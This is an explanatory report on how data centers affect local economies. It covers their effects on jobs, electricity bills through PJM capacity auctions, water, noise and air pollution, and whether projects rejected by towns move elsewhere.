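*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues at Chicago and Yale, covers about 3,130 counties between 1995 and 2020. The paper uses events outside the host counties to isolate the effect of data centers. It measures data centers by their revenue instead of counting buildings, so a county with a large and growing industry counts for more than one with a single small site.

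To predict how much of the industry a county would get, the economists used two older facts about it: how close it is to a long-distance fiber line and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data center revenue in China and the rest of the world. Worldwide demand for computing grew for reasons unrelated to any particular American county, but it brought more data centers to counties with good connections and educated workers. The economists then used only this predicted growth to estimate the effect on employment.

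A roughly 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue was associated with 3.9% more employment in 2020. The figure was 3.8% with data-processing jobs excluded, so almost all of the estimated gain was in other industries.

Comparing counties only with others in the same state removes differences between states, such as between a fast-growing state like Texas and a slow-growing one. The estimate then falls from 3.9% to 2.6% and is no longer statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.5% to a gain of about 5.7%, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the original estimate.

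The method also works only if the two older facts affect employment solely through data centers, which is doubtful for the college-educated population. Cities with many educated people in 1980 had plenty of other reasons to grow after 1995, including the rest of the technology industry, and the method would count some of that growth as an effect of data centers.

In the revised version of the study, Alvarez and colleagues replace the college measure with one based on where the terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build and where a data center could connect to the fiber. They use terrain because fiber companies often followed existing railroads. As a check, they report that the new measure does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centers. Total employment still rises, and so does payroll, which showed no clear long-run gain in the May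 version. The revision's abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so the 3.9% and 2.6% apply only to the May version.

Neither of the May estimates shows that individual workers earned more. The total wages on residents' tax returns rose by 5.9%, but so did the number of returns. Wages per return therefore stayed about the same, which suggests that the county had more earners rather than better-paid ones. In the comparison within states, wages rose slightly faster than returns. Each unit of data center revenue also added about 18 percentage points, or 14 within states, to the growth in home prices since 1995, which was 109% in the average county.

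Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, business scholars at Georgia Tech, used a simpler design in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). They compared the change in each county after its first data center opened with the change in similar counties without one. They found that employment was 0.9% higher on average in the first three years and about 3.5% higher in the longer term. Wages rose by 1.1% at first and 5% later. They also found higher electricity prices.

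In metropolitan counties, employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, while the effects elsewhere were negligible. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* attributes the difference to the businesses already nearby. In a city, a data center can hire local contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers, and its employees can spend their pay at many local businesses. In a rural county, it often has fewer than 100 permanent workers and buys specialized services from elsewhere. Yue and Zeng did find that unemployment fell slightly in rural counties.

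As Alvarez and colleagues point out, this design is the most likely to be skewed by companies choosing places that are growing. A county can resemble its comparison group in the available data and still have better prospects that a company's site selection team has noticed. The gains are also very large for such small workforces. In a metropolitan county with 200,000 jobs, 4.1% is 8,200 jobs. Follow-on projects could account for part of that, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains where more data centers arrived within five years. But some of the 8,200 jobs would probably have come without the data centers.

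### Why the studies disagree

The economist Michael Hicks studied the same question in Texas and found almost no lasting gain in jobs. An earlier version of his work, *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, combined quarterly employment figures for the state's 254 counties with state records of data centers that receive tax breaks. Each new data center brought about 195 jobs in non-residential building construction but no net gain in the information sector, because losses elsewhere in the sector offset new jobs in computing infrastructure.

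The journal version, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026), uses data from 2000 to 2024. Like the earlier version, it finds a short-term rise in construction employment and negligible long-term job growth. Neither large nor small data centers attracted a cluster of technology employers.

Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, reports on an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. After three to five years, local employment was higher by about 2.74 jobs per megawatt of capacity. Most of the gain was in warehousing and transportation or in professional and technical services, with little effect on shops and restaurants.

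| Study | What it compares | Jobs it counts | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (Bahar and Wright, revised) | Places with built projects and places with cancelled ones | Data processing and telecommunications | 100–200 jobs in a typical county |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties more and less suited to data centers by older fiber routes and college populations | All | 3.9% for each unit of log revenue, or 2.6% (not significant) within states |
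| Yue and Zeng | Host counties and similar counties without data centers | All | 0.9% in three years, about 3.5% later |
| Hicks and colleagues | Texas counties with and without data centers | Information, professional services and construction | Negligible in the long term |
| MIT, as reported by Corbett | Areas around data centers that opened in 2000–2023 | All | 2.74 jobs per megawatt |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Bahar and Wright's revised estimate leaves out the restaurants, contractors and other businesses that Yue and Zeng include. Alvarez and colleagues measure the growth of a whole local industry over 25 years, which may involve dozens of buildings, while Yue and Zeng start from a county's first data center. Applying the MIT figure to one of the 62-megawatt projects now in planning gives about 170 jobs, which is within Bahar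 and Wright's range even though the two studies count different industries.

Hicks's finding of no significant effect is also compatible with a gain of 100 or 200 jobs. Employment in a large county can change by more than that in a month, so a statistical test may not detect such a gain. The finding is stronger evidence against a transformed local economy than against the addition of a few dozen technicians.

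The main disagreement is about whether a data center also creates thousands of jobs at other businesses, and the evidence that it does is weaker. Bahar and Wright found a large gain when they compared host counties with counties that had never had a data center, which is close to what Yue and Zeng did. Bahar and Wright no longer report that gain now that they use cancelled projects as the comparison. Until someone estimates total employment with an equally strict comparison, a gain in the low hundreds of jobs is the safer expectation for a single data center. A metropolitan area that attracts many could gain considerably more.

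The employment data go no later than 2024, so they mostly describe buildings much smaller than the new AI campuses. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, the 1-gigawatt campus in Lebanon would add 2,740 jobs to the area, but Meta expects to employ only about 300 people there. New campuses use far more power per employee, so older ratios will probably overstate how many jobs they create.

### How the industry reaches larger totals

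Companies and trade groups usually estimate jobs with an input-output model, which traces spending through the economy. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes how it works. The analyst starts with the direct jobs in building and running the data center. Spending on supplies creates indirect jobs at other companies, and workers at all of these companies spend their pay, which creates induced jobs. The model estimates the indirect and induced jobs with multipliers based on how industries in the area buy from one another. The total can be several times the number of people who work at the data center.

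Hicks's main objection is that these models count gross jobs, not net ones. Suppose a data center hires 50 people and the model adds 100 jobs at suppliers and shops, for a total of 150. If 30 of the 50 left other local employers who could not replace them, the county gained at most 120 jobs. It gained even fewer if some of the suppliers served the data center instead of other customers. The model leaves out these losses because it assumes that every employer can always find more workers.

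PwC used this kind of model in its national study for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, and so did the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a regional business group, in its reports on Virginia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) gives a headline figure of 5,200 jobs supported by one data center. The headline doesn't show how many of those jobs are permanent or how many would be in the data center's town. An earlier Chamber release was more informative, giving figures of 1,688 local workers during construction and 157 local jobs a year afterwards, including those at suppliers.

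The 157 falls within Bahar and Wright's range, so the method doesn't have to produce huge totals. Hicks praises an input-output study of data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, that estimated 154 construction jobs a year and 37 permanent jobs for a single data center. Totals grow mainly when the analyst adds construction jobs to operations jobs or includes suppliers across the country.

Data centers can also support real jobs at suppliers. Amazon told Skinner that its data center investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs last year, including jobs at the companies that make its equipment. A study of host counties would miss jobs at a cooling-equipment factory in another state, so its smaller total doesn't disprove Amazon's. But Amazon's figure doesn't show how many jobs will be near a given data center, which is what a community that approves one for the sake of jobs wants to know.

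Critics can understate the total in the same way. *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026), from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, estimates that as few as 23,000 people had permanent jobs at American data centers in 2024. That is about six people for each of roughly 4,000 data centers, which seems low even though many sites are small. According to Hicks, official statistics show more than 500,000 workers in data processing and hosting, but that category also includes office staff at hosting companies. The true number is probably between the two.

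Food & Water Watch got 1.12 jobs per megawatt for Virginia by dividing two years of job growth in that industry by the data center capacity that the utility Dominion Energy had connected. That is less than half the MIT figure, which also includes jobs in other industries.

### The building trades' case

Most construction workers move from one temporary job to the next, so a steady series of projects matters more to them than how long each one lasts. If companies keep building data centers in the same area, the construction work can support an electrician's whole career there.

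Unions across the country were reporting strong new demand for their members when PBS covered a proposed $8 billion data center campus in Janesville, Wisconsin. The developer promised at least 13,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones at the site, where a General Motors plant had been demolished. Garrik Harwick, the business manager of an electricians' union local, thought the work could go to "Joe the plumber up the street". Oracle expects local unions to fill many of the roughly 4,000 construction jobs at each of its campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin.

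Some research supports the idea of steady work. In the May version of Bahar and Wright's paper, construction employment was 11% higher six years after the first data center opened, long after the first building would have been finished. They attribute this to companies building campuses in phases and to further data centers, which often followed within two to four years. The estimate has the same weakness as their figure for total employment, because growing counties also need new houses and offices. Alvarez and colleagues found that the construction gains were much larger in the first 10 to 15 years than later.

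But few places get a long series of projects. Almost three-quarters of the country's data center capacity is in 33 of its 3,143 counties, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Small Towns Are Betting That the Data Center Boom Will Never End*. A union electrician in northern Virginia can expect another data center project after the current one, while an electrician in a rural county with a single campus may have to leave when it opens.

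Workers also often come from outside the area. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that companies like to hire locally because it builds goodwill, but look further away when they can't find the people they need. Most small towns don't have enough electricians and pipefitters for a project that needs 4,000 workers at once.

Many workers came to Abilene, Texas, after work on a data center campus began there in 2024, and a housing shortage followed, as described in *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) and *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026). The city approved new housing faster and allowed several new RV parks, and universities had to find more rooms for students who could no longer get cheap short-term rentals (KTTZ, 2026). Landlords and shops gain from the newcomers, but residents who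 rent may lose more than they gain, especially if they don't work in construction.

For a traveling electrician, a series of projects in several states is still steady work, so the building trades have a good argument that data centers provide real careers. The argument is weaker for any particular town, because many of the workers may live elsewhere.

### "Jobs all over the place"

In metropolitan areas, Trump's promise has some truth. Local contractors and union members can take much of the construction work and may be able to move on to another data center, and suppliers are close enough to benefit. But the permanent jobs are few relative to the local economy. Bahar and Wright found that counties with only colocation facilities had a median of 366,000 private-sector jobs before the facilities arrived, so another 200 would be an increase of about 0.05%. Yue and Zeng found larger gains that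 would justify Trump's phrase, but it is unclear how much of that growth data centers caused.

In rural areas, the promise of jobs is mostly wrong after construction ends. Outsiders are likely to take many of the construction jobs, and Yue and Zeng found negligible gains in employment and wages. In Quincy, Washington, where data centers dominate the tax base, the high school offers a data center technician certificate, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that it was unclear how many data center jobs there would be for the students.

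A few hundred permanent jobs can still matter in a small place. The median county whose only data centers are hyperscale had 36,000 private-sector jobs before they arrived, so 200 more would be an increase of about 0.6%. In a county with 5,000 jobs, the increase would be 4%, though local people would need the skills to fill the new jobs. Nearly all of those jobs would be at one employer, and for most rural communities tax revenue is a better reason than jobs to accept a data center.

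## Do data centers raise their neighbours' electricity bills, and what other costs do they bring?

Data centers have raised electricity costs in the region where PJM runs the grid and power market, which covers Washington, D.C., and 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and a large new customer can lower other people's bills. The effect on bills depends on whether the grid has power to spare and how utilities and regulators divide the cost of adding more.

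### How one customer can change everyone's bill

A household pays for the electricity it uses and for a share of its utility's fixed costs, such as the cost of power plants and lines. The utility has to recover those costs however much power it sells. If a data center can use existing plants and lines, it takes on part of their cost and everyone else pays less. If the utility has to build new ones and charges all its customers for them, bills can rise.

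Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells 1 million megawatt-hours and spends $40 per megawatt-hour on fuel. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,400. Then a data center opens and uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a steady load of about 57 megawatts.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales (megawatt-hours) | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
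| No data center | $100 million | 1 million | $1,400 |
| The grid has room, and connecting the data center costs $10 million a year | $110 million | 1.5 million | $1,133 |
| The data center needs new plants and lines costing $80 million a year, and all customers share the cost | $180 million | 1.5 million | $1,600 |
| The data center then closes, and the others keep paying for the new plants and lines | $180 million | 1 million | $2,200 |

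In this example, the household gains if the new fixed costs are below $50 million a year and loses if they are above it.

Capacity auctions can raise bills in another way. PJM uses these auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It generally pays every plant in an area the same price, so a little extra demand can make all the capacity more expensive. For example, if existing customers need 1,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, they pay $100,000 a day. If data centers add 60 megawatts and the price rises to $200, the data centers pay $12,000 a day for their own capacity, but the other customers' cost doubles to $200,000. A data center can therefore pay the full market price for everything it uses and still raise other people's bills, even several states away.

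### PJM's capacity auctions

In July 2024 the price in most of PJM's region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024).

The two totals are not directly comparable. The second auction included the whole territory of Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, which had previously arranged its capacity outside the auction. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, and some plants had retired. PJM held the auction about ten months before it needed the capacity, instead of the usual three years or more, so developers had little time to build new plants in response to the high price. Only 110 of the 135,684 megawatts PJM bought came from new generation.

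Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated how much less each auction would have cost without existing or forecast data centers. The table combines figures from its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Year of supply, from June | Total cost | Cost due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
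| 2026–27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028–29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

Brookings says data centers account for nearly two-thirds of the increase from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, but the monitor's 63% is a share of the whole $14.7 billion.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, gives a lower figure. It attributes about half of the rise in the capacity price between those two auctions to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes to market rules, plant retirements and other factors. The monitor estimated the effect of removing every data center, including those that had been running for years, while E3 divided the change from one auction to the next among its causes. When supply is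 this tight, removing any one of several causes might have prevented much of the increase, so there is no single correct share to assign to data centers.

The percentages in the table fall even though the data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 megawatts in the first of the four auctions to 21,470 in the last. A price cap that PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, held down the cost of the two middle auctions. Without it, the 2027–28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more.

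Customers are also paying for data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027–28 relates to projects that had not been built when PJM held the auction. Forecasts have changed quickly. In 2022 PJM expected total demand in Dominion's territory to grow by about 5,700 megawatts by 2037, but its 2025 forecast had data centers alone adding more than 20,000, according to IEEFA's *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices* (2025). If some of these projects open late or never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

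The monitor estimated that data centers' effect on capacity prices added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole cost.

Utility Dive (2026) notes that this estimate leaves out any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, found that PJM's customers would pay about $4.4 billion for data center transmission projects approved in 2024, according to a Utility Dive article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Data centers primary reason for high* (2025). That is about $65 per person in the region, though utilities usually recover such costs over decades.

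### What else has raised bills

As far as anyone has measured, most of the recent increase in wholesale costs has causes other than data centers, even in PJM. The cost of a megawatt-hour there rose by $38.34, or 50%, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The $11.11 that the monitor attributes to data centers could account for at most 29% of that increase. The price of the electricity itself accounts for 61%.

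Fuel is a large part of that price. Energy costs rose by 51% in 2025, and fuel and related supplies accounted for 58.5% of the rise in PJM's real-time energy price, with natural gas the biggest component. Transmission costs rose by only 4.5%, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Data centers may also have raised the energy price, because higher demand makes the grid rely on more expensive plants, but the monitor has not quantified this effect.

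New supply has also been slow to arrive. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, blame constraints outside the market for holding back new power plants while PJM expects peak summer demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. Utilities had little recent experience with such growth. American electricity use grew by an average of only 0.5% a year between 2005 and 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. The review warns that companies can build data centers faster than utilities can add power plants and lines, which could shift costs to consumers.

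Bills have also risen nationwide. According to Brookings, residential electricity rates rose about 32% between July 2020 and July 2025, a period that began before the AI boom.

### The evidence beyond PJM

The evidence suggests that growing demand doesn't always raise electricity prices. E3 found the largest rate increases where demand fell, which fits the idea that losing sales leaves fewer customers to cover fixed costs. E3 reports that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found much the same, except in PJM's region.

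Texas also had roughly stable prices for three years despite its many data centers, according to *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry. SemiAnalysis expected average bills in PJM's region to be about 15% higher in 2026 than before the AI boom, and attributed the increase to the design of PJM's capacity market. Texas has no such capacity auction. The comparison is good evidence that rules affect how much customers pay, but it doesn't show that data centers played no part, because PJM's rules would have cost customers much less if demand had not grown.

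Georgia Tech reports that Yue and Zeng found electricity prices rose by about 5% after a county's first data center opened, in places where they could measure the effect cleanly. As with their job estimates, part of the increase could reflect companies choosing counties that were already growing.

In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues estimated that prices were 0.9% higher in 2020 for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 0.1% and was no longer statistically significant. Data centers may tend to be in states where prices rose for other reasons. But utilities often charge the same rates across many counties, so a comparison within a state can miss costs spread among them.

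The size of these estimates is also uncertain. The paper puts the average rise in electricity prices between 1995 and 2020 at 3.8%, although the national average price rose by roughly half. The economists used a formula that approximates percentage changes for large numbers but not for very small ones. If they entered prices in dollars per kilowatt-hour, their 0.9% would be about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a much bigger effect, though it would still nearly disappear in comparisons within states.

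All of these data end in 2020, before the AI boom. The revised version of the paper finds that data centers' effect on prices appears later than their effect on jobs, so studies of earlier years may understate their current effect on prices.

### "They're making their own power plants"

Trump's claim in August that data centers take no power from the grid is false as a general statement. PJM expects to serve 21,470 megawatts of data center demand at the peak in 2028–29. In Texas, about 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the state's main grid when Governor Greg Abbott halted them. Trump's pledge also contradicts the claim, because a company that took nothing from the grid would not need to promise to pay for grid upgrades.

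Some companies are building private power plants, and the administration has encouraged this. Axios reported that the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance in July that plants with no connection to the public grid are exempt from the federal Acid Rain Program. A data center that supplies all its own power should not raise capacity prices, but it can still compete with utilities for natural gas, and its neighbors may have to live beside a new power plant.

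Trump has also overstated AI's energy needs. On 8 July, at a NATO summit in Turkey, he said that the AI industry needs more energy than the United States produces. Jacobson (2026), in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, rated this "Mostly False" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, because even the highest projections put data centers at about 25% of national demand. The lower projections are still large enough that grid operators have to plan for them.

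### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March. Trump said it would let the country build AI infrastructure without American families "being forced to pick up the tab", The Washington Times (2026) reported. The text, in White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five promises:

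1. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
2. They will pay for all the new lines and other grid upgrades their data centers require.
3. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them.
4. They will hire local workers and set up training programs.
5. They will work with grid operators and, whenever possible, offer their backup generators during shortages.

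In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors joined the pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Wider support should help, because technology companies need utilities and states to agree to the separate rates. But the pledge sets no deadlines or penalties and appoints nobody to check whether companies comply.

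NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the pledge has answered residents' concerns about subsidizing data centers. But Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under the current rules because, as in the auction example above, a company can pay for all its capacity and still raise the price for everyone else.

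The first promise would solve this if companies took it literally. If a company added, at the same time, as much dependable capacity as its data center used, the auction price would stay roughly unchanged. Buying power from an existing plant would not have the same effect, because other customers would need to replace that power. For companies that cannot bring their own supply, Bowring proposes a separate auction in which data centers would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants. Other customers would then avoid both the higher price and the risk that the data centers never open.

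The law Trump signed on 3 December makes part of the pledge legally binding by requiring developers to pay for the generation and transmission they need. How well it protects households will depend on whether regulators count the higher capacity prices everyone else pays as a cost of data centers.

### Large-load tariffs and the federal orders

A large-load tariff turns promises like these into terms that a state regulator can enforce. It typically commits a very large customer to a long contract, a minimum payment and some form of financial security. At the invented utility, the data center might have to keep paying the $80 million a year for new plants and lines after it closed. The household's bill would then return to $1,400 instead of rising to $2,200.

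How well a tariff or service agreement protects other customers depends on its terms. In August, Microsoft argued in a federal filing that the agreements for data centers in Wisconsin fail to protect other customers (Howland, 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*). Microsoft was disputing its own terms there, so it also had its own interests at stake. In PJM's region, a utility can use a tariff to charge a data center for the lines and plants that serve it, but the tariff cannot stop the data center's demand from raising the price in a regional auction.

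Federal regulators have authority over that wider market. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM and those serving New England, New York, California and large parts of the Midwest and Great Plains. It preliminarily found that the operators' rules may be unjust and unreasonable because they do not deal adequately with data centers and other large users, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*.

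According to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*, FERC gave grid operators 60 days to defend their rules or propose new ones, and 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. The orders themselves do not change any rates or rules. They grew out of an October 2025 Energy Department request for "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connections, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). That aim could conflict with lowering bills, because connecting data centers faster without adding supply would make capacity scarcer.

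In August PJM asked FERC to approve a plan for new customers that use 50 megawatts or more. From June 2027, those without their own capacity would have to cut their power use when the grid is under strain, such as in a heat wave, before PJM turns to other pre-emergency measures. PJM would also leave them out of the demand that sets the capacity price. Writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, Chilsen (2026) welcomed leaving them out in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, because customers have no reason to buy capacity for a data center that will switch off when supply runs short.

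The plan depends on states to work. It would let data centers be paid for cutting their electricity use, and states would decide which customers cover that cost. PJM pointed out that companies could waive the payment and that the pledge obliges them to do so.

As of November, PJM still planned to hold its next auction in December with data centers in the forecast. The market monitor and consumer advocates from several states urged it to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, arguing that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

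### Water, noise and air pollution

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. That is only about 50 gallons per American, but a large data center can strain a small town's supply, especially in a dry summer. Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals for public water supplies rose in counties where the industry grew.

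The industry's answer is closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of letting it evaporate. This can greatly reduce a data center's water use, but it often takes more electricity, which can add to demand on the grid and to water use at power plants. Residents therefore need to know which system a project will use.

Noise comes mainly from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from backup generators during tests and power cuts. It affects few people, but they can't easily escape it. JLARC found in 2024 that about a third of Virginia's data centers were near homes. Developers can put up sound barriers, choose quieter fans and leave more space around the building. These measures are much easier to include in the design than to add later, so a town has good reason to set noise limits before it approves a project.

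Most of the air pollution from data centers comes from the power plants that supply them. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates that powering an average data center opening between 2024 and 2030 will cause $4.9 million a year in local air pollution damage, compared with $1.2 million for those that opened between 2010 and 2023. The increase comes from larger buildings, since the pollution per unit of power shows no clear trend. Choosing cleaner locations would therefore do little to reduce the national total.

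The people who breathe this pollution may live far from the data center. A private gas plant on the site would bring some of it closer, so Trump's preferred way of protecting electricity bills could worsen the air for neighbors. Companies can reduce the damage by adding cleaner power, but buying it from an existing wind farm may do little if other customers then use more gas-fired power. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also found that data centers, unlike many other sources of pollution, are not concentrated in poorer communities or those with larger non-White populations.

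Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Muller, which estimated that data centers caused about $25 billion in external damages in 2025, with Texas and Virginia accounting for 30%. External damages are costs that fall on people other than the buyer and seller, in this case from the carbon emissions and local air pollution of generating electricity. Muller put data centers' electricity use at 250 million megawatt-hours that year, so the damage comes to about $100 per megawatt-hour, not far below the total wholesale cost of power in PJM. The estimate does not subtract any benefits from the computing. Much of the climate damage will fall on people outside the United States, and none of the $25 billion appears on a host town's electricity bills.

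## Would rejected projects go elsewhere, and would China gain?

Two of the claims in Trump's post are hard to reconcile. He writes that "plenty of other places" want data centers, which would mean that a town's refusal does the country little harm, because the company will build somewhere else. He also claims that refusals help China, which would be true only if companies were running out of other places to build.

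One town's refusal could make no difference to China even if Trump is right that the opposition as a whole does. Suppose companies want to build 100 data centers, and 120 towns have suitable sites and would accept one. The first 20 refusals only move projects to other towns. Each refusal after that leaves a project without a site, so the national total falls. If more towns were willing, it would take more refusals to reach that point, and China would have less to gain.

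Refusals can also slow construction even while other towns are still willing to host data centers. A company that moves needs new land, new permits and a new study of the local grid, and its second choice may have more expensive power.

### What happens to a project after a town says no

Nobody appears to publicly track where rejected projects go, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a proposed data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected and, consistent with Trump's post, said it would look for another site in the southeast of the state.

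It is often hard to tell whether a project has moved. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, shortly before the city council was due to vote. It was already building in Fort Wayne, also in Indiana, and outsiders can't easily find out whether the servers planned for Indianapolis went there, went somewhere else or were dropped.

Some rejected projects stay on the same site but change their design. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large development called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water.

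Fortune (2026) reported in June that Kevin O'Leary had announced he would halve the 40,000-acre footprint of the data center he is backing in Utah, citing "alarm surrounding this project". County commissioners had unanimously approved the project the month before. The plan was for 9 gigawatts, more electricity than the whole state uses. The smaller site may not mean a smaller data center, since Meta's 5-gigawatt Hyperion campus covers only about 3,200 acres.

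In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott's halt mostly delayed developers. His order of 3 August threatened to deny a grid connection to any project that failed to comply with the audit (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had all pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use, according to *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (Weber, 2026). Smaller developers may have been less cooperative, since Abbott said fewer than 10% of data center companies had answered a state request for information.

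Abbott also froze environmental permits in September and lifted the freeze in November, according to Radcliffe's *Ted Cruz Blames China for Data Center Water Fears*. Lifting it cleared the way for several large developments, including a SpaceX supercomputing facility near Boca Chica and a CloudBurst project near San Marcos, the city that had banned data centers. A city's ban does not apply outside its limits, so its residents can end up living near a data center that pays the city no property tax. The reprieve in Texas may be short, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new halt until the legislature passes stricter laws.

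Trump later proposed taxing data centers built overseas, but there is little evidence that local refusals send projects abroad. American companies do build a lot in other countries. In one estimate, Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of the largest cloud companies' investment is outside the United States. But companies also build abroad to be near foreign customers and to comply with foreign data laws, so a new data center in Europe doesn't show that an American town rejected one.

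### Is opposition or electricity the tighter limit?

A large data center needs power, land, fiber connections and permission to build. A town may want one but have no spare power, so fewer places can host a data center than are willing to.

About 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, which is about 1.4% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships. But most of the others would never have attracted a large project. Refusals matter more in the few places where companies most want to build, and a statewide pause matters more than a pause in any one town.

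Electricity is already scarce in some of those places. Stan (2026) points out in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 fell short of the grid operator's reliability target. The National reports that the industry was struggling to secure power and equipment before more states and cities began considering limits. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, also cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, and notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

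These delays can overlap with the ones that opponents cause. If a data center must wait four years for a grid connection, a one-year moratorium on permits may add no further delay, provided the utility keeps working on the connection. The Texas audit was different because it held up the connections themselves. Residents also fight new transmission lines and power plants, so local opposition may be causing part of the electricity shortage.

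For now, power, equipment and labor probably hold back the national total more than residents do. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, even though New York and Texas both began their pauses in that quarter. The pauses may still do harm, because companies were filling buildings that local governments had approved well before, and this year's refusals may not affect equipment purchases until 2027 or 2028. Walker (2026) reports in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that several Wall Street banks have already named political opposition as a risk to the entire AI sector.

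### How large is the Golden Goose?

Gioino's figure of 1.4% of GDP for AI computing investment appears to cover more than AI. Epoch AI's own account, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), puts AI data centers, hardware and networking equipment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. It puts all computing infrastructure at about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. Gioino's figures are close to those for all computing infrastructure, though she gives 0.7% as the share a year earlier, not as the 2015–2022 average. Even at 0.8%, AI infrastructure was the leading source of growth in private investment.

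AI investment's contribution to economic growth depends on how much that investment increases, so it differs from the investment's share of GDP. If AI investment stayed at 0.8% of GDP for years, it would be large but would add little to the growth rate.

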